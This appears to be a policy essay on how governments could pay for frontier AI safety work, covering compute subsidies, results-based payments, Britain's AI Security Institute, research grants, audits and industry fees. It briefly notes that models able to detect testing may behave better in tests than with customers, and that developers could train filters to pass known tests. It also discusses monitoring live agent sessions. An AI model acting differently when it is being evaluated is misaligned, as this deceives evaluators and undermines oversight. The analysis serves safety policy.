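Nobody knows θ for frontier models. The paper cites earlier experiments in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger, but that is weak evidence about systems that could cause a catastrophe. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that making compute more expensive would probably help if safety takes a growing share of compute as AI becomes more capable. In that case, a general compute subsidy would do harm.

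### Helping one developer

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Very cheap compute puts the developer so far ahead of its rivals that it no longer has to put everything into performance and can do a great deal of safety work. A smaller subsidy often makes a disaster more likely, because the race stays close and both sides have a reason to push harder on performance. In one of the paper's examples, safety first falls as one developer's compute gets cheaper, and rises only once its lead is overwhelming.

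Subsidizing the more careful developer may not avoid this, because its rival may respond by putting less effort into safety. Suppose the careful developer has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has a 90 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both avoid one is 85.5 percent. A subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 96 percent, but the rival moves staff from safety to performance to keep up, and its chance falls to 85 percent. The chance that both avoid a disaster is then 81.6 percent. These figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism in the model.

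Whether it is safer to subsidise the more careful developer or its rival depends on why that developer is careful. If it believes safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks safety is almost free, subsidising the careful one is better, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only slightly, subsidising the careful one can be worse than subsidising its rival. When the careful developer instead expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, the paper finds many cases in which subsidising the less careful one is safer. Unlike a careless developer, a careful one mostly keeps its safety standards when it falls behind.

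Subsidizing the developer that gets more performance from its compute is often safer than subsidizing the one behind, because it widens the lead. But if every developer can cause a disaster and θ is very high, subsidizing neither is safer than giving either one a modest subsidy.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The prize is fixed. If developers also gain from reaching powerful AI sooner, even an enormous subsidy no longer guarantees safety.
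- Developers choose once, at the same time, and know each other's abilities and beliefs. They cannot watch a rival and respond later.
- No developer can enter or leave the race.
- Compute is the only input. In reality, a shortage of researchers could limit safety work however cheap chips become.
- Safety improves with compute according to a simple formula, for which there is much less evidence than there is for performance.

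Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but they did not prove them mathematically. The model is therefore best read as a warning that good intentions can fail, and a government cannot use it to decide which company to support.

### Paying only for safety compute

The subsidy in the model lowers the price of all compute, and the developer can spend the saving on anything. A real scheme might pay only for compute verified as safety work. The paper does not examine this case, but its equations can be solved with separate prices for safety work and other work.

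The table does so for two identical developers, either of which could cause a disaster. It assumes that α and β are both 0.5, that each developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning, and that, without a subsidy, each has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster.

| | Chance of a disaster if θ = 0.5 | Chance of a disaster if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 9.8% | 9.8% |
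| All compute at half price | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| Only safety compute at half price | 7.9% | 8.3% |

With these values, paying only for safety compute reduces the risk in both cases, even the one where a general subsidy increases it. This is a strong reason to tie public money to verified work.

Developers still do more capability work under the narrower subsidy. If θ is 1.5, they buy 14 percent more compute for performance, even though they pay full price for it. Better safety lowers the expected cost of raising performance, much as a driver with better brakes may go faster. A condition that limits capability spending could prevent this, but developers would want more money to accept it.

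Relabelling affects risk as well as the budget. A developer that can pass off any job as safety work in effect gets all its compute at half price, and the table shows that if θ is 1.5, the risk is then higher than with no subsidy.

### Paying for results

Verification can confirm that a developer did safety work but not that the work was any good. Paying for wages and chip-hours rewards spending, so a developer that needs twice as much compute to reach the same level of safety receives twice as much aid. A developer that finds a cheaper method keeps only part of the saving, because its aid falls with its costs.

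A government could instead pay for results, for example by giving a developer a fixed sum if outside testers get past its model's safeguards in no more than 5 percent of attempts. The developer would keep all the savings from finding a cheaper way to meet this standard, and would get nothing for an expensive filter that failed to meet it. It would also gain nothing by relabelling other spending as safety work, because the payment would not depend on how much it spent. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* similarly suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit is probably much better than simply changing the price of compute.

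Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. A developer that knows the test can train its filter to pass while leaving the model open to other attacks. Models that can detect testing may also behave better during tests than with customers. The funder should therefore keep the tests secret, change them often and choose the testers itself, paying them the same whether the model passes or fails.

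With a single pass mark, developers just below it would work hard to cross it, but those far below or already above it would have little reason to improve. In China, companies clustered just above the research threshold, and at least half of the large companies that could have reached it did not try. A payment that rose with each percentage point of improvement would avoid this problem, but the funder would need a more precise test.

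Safety scores can also rise because a model has become more capable in general, as Arbel warns. A government that paid for better scores could then end up paying developers to build more powerful models. It could limit this by comparing each model with others of similar capability, but there would be few models to compare at the frontier because only a few developers have them.

Precise tests get expensive when failures are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At $2 each, roughly the average in the benchmark study by Kapoor and colleagues, that would cost $60,000, and longer or expert-run tests would cost far more. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, and testers cannot count the catastrophes that a safety programme has prevented.

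Paying for results therefore suits work with a clear test, such as filters and protection against theft, but suits early research badly, because a good project can fail and a small company may not survive a year without payment. A funder could cover part of the cost of such research as it happens and pay the rest once outsiders have reproduced the finding. Of the €7.5 million grant, for example, it might pay €4.5 million towards costs and hold back €3 million. The amount held back would have to be small enough for a company to risk losing it.

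In the British study, patents were convincing evidence because nobody was paying for them. As a further safeguard, an AI safety scheme could likewise run some tests that never affect the payment, using methods the developers have not seen. If scores improved only on the tests that do affect payment, the government would know it was paying for better test results and not for safer models.

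## Could public money buy safety work without paying developers?

Governments can also fund AI safety work without paying developers, and most of the public money they set aside for it in 2026 went to other recipients. Britain runs its own testing body and funds outside researchers. The EU shares the cost of test sites, and several governments give free computer time to academics and small firms. This spending can replace some of the research and testing that developers would otherwise fund, but not their filters, monitoring or security, which have to run on the company's own systems every day. For those, the main alternative to a subsidy is a law that makes the developer pay.

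### A public body that tests models

Britain has the best-funded public tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government. In mid-2026 AISI reported a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. By July it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of the science ministry, DSIT (2026). The government had allocated AISI £240 million in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, nearly two years' worth of the earlier budget.

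Other governments spend much less. The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Canada promised its own AI safety institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024. Even AISI is small beside the companies it tests. Its budget, about $80 million based on the Associated Press comparison, is 4 percent of the nearly $2 billion a year assumed earlier for Anthropic's safety compute.

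A public tester can take over some of a developer's pre-release evaluations, particularly those that need secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. It also provides results from people who do not work for the developer, which the developer cannot buy for itself. Mint argues that AISI's lack of commercial conflicts makes it well suited to evaluating frontier models. But many of its staff came from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often for lower pay. Some may want to go back, which creates a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than depending on a developer for their salaries.

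Free testing can be a subsidy. Suppose the earlier €50 million safety bill includes €4 million of legally required tests, and a public body starts running those tests free of charge. If the developer then stops running them itself, it gains as much as it would from a €4 million grant, and the public pays for work the law already required. This could soon matter in Britain, where the prime minister is offering AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A government could prevent this by refusing to count its own tests towards a developer's legal duties. Some tests would then be run twice, but the second result would be worth having because a different organisation produced it.

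### A tester without a right to test

AISI relies on developers for access to unreleased models, though not for its budget, and it has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

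The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access in general. But AISI said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. After the restrictions ended, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last. A larger budget would not have solved this problem, because AISI lacked permission to use the model.

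A law could solve part of the problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and block a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This separation answers the Tony Blair Institute's objection, in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. Developers may tell a tester more if it can't punish them for what it finds.

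Britain's powers would still have limits. The largest developers are American, and one of them could respond to a British demand by not selling its model in Britain. The White House could also forbid the company to comply.

Donated computing creates another kind of dependence. In October 2026 the British government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, or as much as twice the public money. If both companies price the credits normally and earn nearly seven times what they spend on serving customers, as Anthropic did in early 2026, providing £200 million of credits would cost them only about £29 million, plus any sales lost to a chip shortage.

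The lab will not primarily test its donors' models, so the conflict of interest is limited. The larger risk is that it builds its tools around two suppliers and then has to pay full price when the credits run out. A public tester that accepted similar credits would have a more serious problem, because a developer could stop providing them after one bad result. The tester could reduce this risk by getting the credits in advance, under a contract that the developer cannot cancel because of a finding.

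### Shared test sites and computers

The EU has put more of its effort into facilities that many companies can use. In 2023 it began co-financing four networks of "testing and experimentation facilities", for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. Their combined budget is about €220 million over five years, so the current funding runs out around the end of 2027. The EU pays half, and the participating countries and organisations pay the rest. The EU wanted the networks to plan to support themselves after that funding ends, mainly by charging for their services. Small firms can get a discount under the same state aid exemption for innovation services that covers outside testing.

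These sites let a company test a farm robot or a medical imaging system in realistic conditions before selling it. They are useful for ordinary product safety but have little to do with frontier models. A frontier developer will not send its model's weights to a shared site, where more people could steal them, and it can check whether its chatbot gives advice on weapons without a test field.

A test site for frontier models would also struggle to support itself, much as the smallest regional airports do. Suppose it costs €10 million a year to keep open and charges €50,000 for a test that costs €10,000 to run. It would need 250 paid tests a year to break even. If five developers each bought ten tests, it would earn €2 million towards its fixed costs and need €8 million from somewhere else.

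Free computer time is easier to provide because the same machines serve many purposes. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, lets small firms and start-ups apply for free time through a network of "AI Factories". When this access opened in 2025, a fast-track application could cover up to 50,000 chip-hours, worth €150,000 at the €3 an hour used earlier. Britain's AI Research Resource gives free public compute to researchers, businesses and start-ups, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. UKRI, the country's main research funder, also has up to £250 million to expand cloud capacity for researchers. The United States has piloted a similar national resource.

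A firm that builds monitoring tools could use this computing time for its experiments, but so could a firm that wants to build a more powerful model. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) found that most public compute schemes mainly serve researchers, and recommended that governments consider attaching conditions to access. Such conditions are essential for safety, because a general compute subsidy can increase the risk, as it sometimes does in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

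Davies and Vipra also compare public computers with vouchers that users spend at commercial providers. Vouchers are quicker to set up, but they may subsidise the large cloud companies and leave the country as dependent on them as before. In safety research, vouchers could also benefit a developer's investors, because a researcher testing one of Anthropic's models could spend a public voucher with Amazon or Google, which are both investors in Anthropic.

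Software may be the cheapest shared facility, because an extra user costs the government almost nothing, whereas an extra user of a supercomputer takes chip time from somebody else. AISI gives away Inspect, a set of tools for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become an industry standard and reduce the cost of starting a testing firm, if the government keeps supporting it. Users would depend on AISI for updates, but the code is open, so they could maintain it themselves if the funding stopped.

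### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also pays people outside the government. The largest of its funds, the Alignment Project, supports research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had over £27 million by then, which would average around £450,000 per project, but the ministry was planning a second round for the summer. Researchers also get advice from AISI's scientists and access to compute. A smaller programme, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000.

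OpenAI subsidises the government through the Alignment Project, to which it gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other contributors include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several charities, and public funders from Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI gets a good deal, because for every pound it gave, the fund has nearly £5 to spend on research that OpenAI will be able to read. Its rivals can also read the results, including those that gave nothing.

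The free-riding argument for public money supports grants like these more strongly than grants to developers, because a public funder wants other companies to copy the results. They also avoid most of the accounting problems of a developer's shared pool of compute. A university laboratory could still relabel an existing project as safety research, but it has no capability division to divert the money to.

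They replace only part of a developer's research, though. A team outside the company can develop a way to detect deception and test it on openly available models, but someone inside then has to adapt it to an unreleased model with a different design, and keep adapting it. If the developer responds to the outside research by shrinking its own team, the public has again paid for work the company would have funded. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, described the grants as a complement to its internal work. That is the right intention, but it doesn't commit the company to keeping that work at its present size.

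Developer money could also influence what the researchers study. The project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and a researcher from Google DeepMind. Both are well qualified, and there is no sign that either has steered grants towards a company's interests. But the people running a fund that gets a fifth of its money from OpenAI might hesitate to support a project designed to show that OpenAI's safeguards fail. The government could remove that worry fairly cheaply by replacing the £5.6 million, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Alternatively, a compulsory levy on all developers would keep their money without letting any of them threaten to withdraw it.

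Managing grants takes time from a small staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical team, for example by becoming a research funder. A separate research agency could run the grants, with AISI advising on which problems matter most.

The United States has no equivalent fund on this scale devoted to frontier AI safety, and the bill that comes closest provides no money. Representative Kevin Kiley introduced it on 3 December 2025. It would require the National Academy of Sciences to publish principles for AI research and, within a year, send Congress a proposal for safe AI research grants with a budget and timetable, according to the bill tracker Congress.wiki. By May 2026 it had not advanced past introduction. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passed, Congress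 would still need to vote for the grants themselves.

### Work that cannot leave the company

The table sorts the main running costs by whether outsiders could do the work or the developer has to do it. The boundaries are a matter of judgment and depend on how much access the developer gives outsiders.

| Running cost | Work outsiders could do | Work the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Methods for many models, tried on openly available ones | Adapting methods to unreleased models |
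| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities and checks on company results | Tests during training, and repairs afterwards |
| Classifiers | Attempts to get past them | Running them on live traffic and retraining them |
| Monitoring of agents | Reviews of a sample of past sessions | Watching live sessions and stopping dangerous ones |
| Incident response | Investigating the damage to other organisations | Shutting down the system and keeping its records |
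| Security | Practice attacks on the company's defences | Controlling who can reach the weights |

Monitoring is the clearest example of safety work that is hard to buy without paying the developer. A government that wanted to monitor a company's agents itself would need a live copy of what millions of customers were doing, much of it confidential. Many people would reasonably see that as mass surveillance. The government would also be slow to respond to problems, because someone at the company would still have to stop the agent.

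Incident response is easier to share. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Such a unit could help a hospital attacked by an agent and trace what happened. But it would rely on the developer to report the incident and hand over the records, and the developer would still need its own team on call.

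### Audits that developers pay for

The law can require developers to pay for safety work that public bodies cannot take over. The EU's AI Act already requires some of this work. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and send the government confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Developers would pay the staff who write the reports, and the government would need people who could understand them.

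Illinois has chosen to require audits, in which developers must pay outsiders to check whether they are following their own safety rules. The public doesn't pay for the audit, and if the auditors are strict, the developer also has to fund whatever monitoring it promised. The audit replaces a public inspection, but not the safety work being inspected.

When a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor depends on the developer for income, and the developer can hire a more lenient one the next year. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.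 These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The same method could work for AI, but only if there are enough auditors to assign. Their findings would also be harder to check than a pollution reading, which has a correct value, because two good teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Britain is trying to increase the supply of auditors with an £11 million fund for AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. If a few developers are the auditors' only customers, random assignment would make the auditors less dependent on any one developer, but they would still depend on the industry.

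Developers have also promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, though no law requires it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who will pay these evaluators, how much they will see or to whom they will report. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an evaluator with secure public funding would still learn less if the company's staff were afraid to talk.

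### Fees for a public tester

Developers could pay a public tester instead of a private auditor, as US drug companies have done since 1992 by paying fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can go on sale. The fee for an application that includes clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 budget year, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human medicines. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers and shorten its delays.

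In return for the industry's fees, the FDA accepted deadlines for reviewing medicines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years when the law comes up for renewal. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that medicines approved shortly before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than others, although the FDA disputed their data. Congress has renewed the fees each time. Letting them lapse would force the agency to dismiss many of its reviewers, so in practice the five-year limit has led to renegotiation instead of ending the fees.

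An AI scheme could copy one safeguard from the law. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a minimum level, so politicians cannot replace the whole public budget with industry money. A fee also has to be the same whether the tester's findings are good or bad.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of about $68 billion a year. A 0.12 percent levy on that would raise about $80 million, enough to pay for a body the size of AISI. A levy on revenue would be better than a charge for each model, because a per-model charge would encourage developers to present new models as updates of old ones and give the tester a reason to want more submissions.

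Drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they cannot sell a medicine without its approval. An AI developer in the United States or Britain needs no such approval, so charging a fee would require a new law, and the tester would also need a right of access. Only a few companies would pay, so losing one could remove a large part of the tester's budget. A reserve worth a year's spending, built up from the fees, would let the tester publish a damaging result without first working out whether it could afford to.
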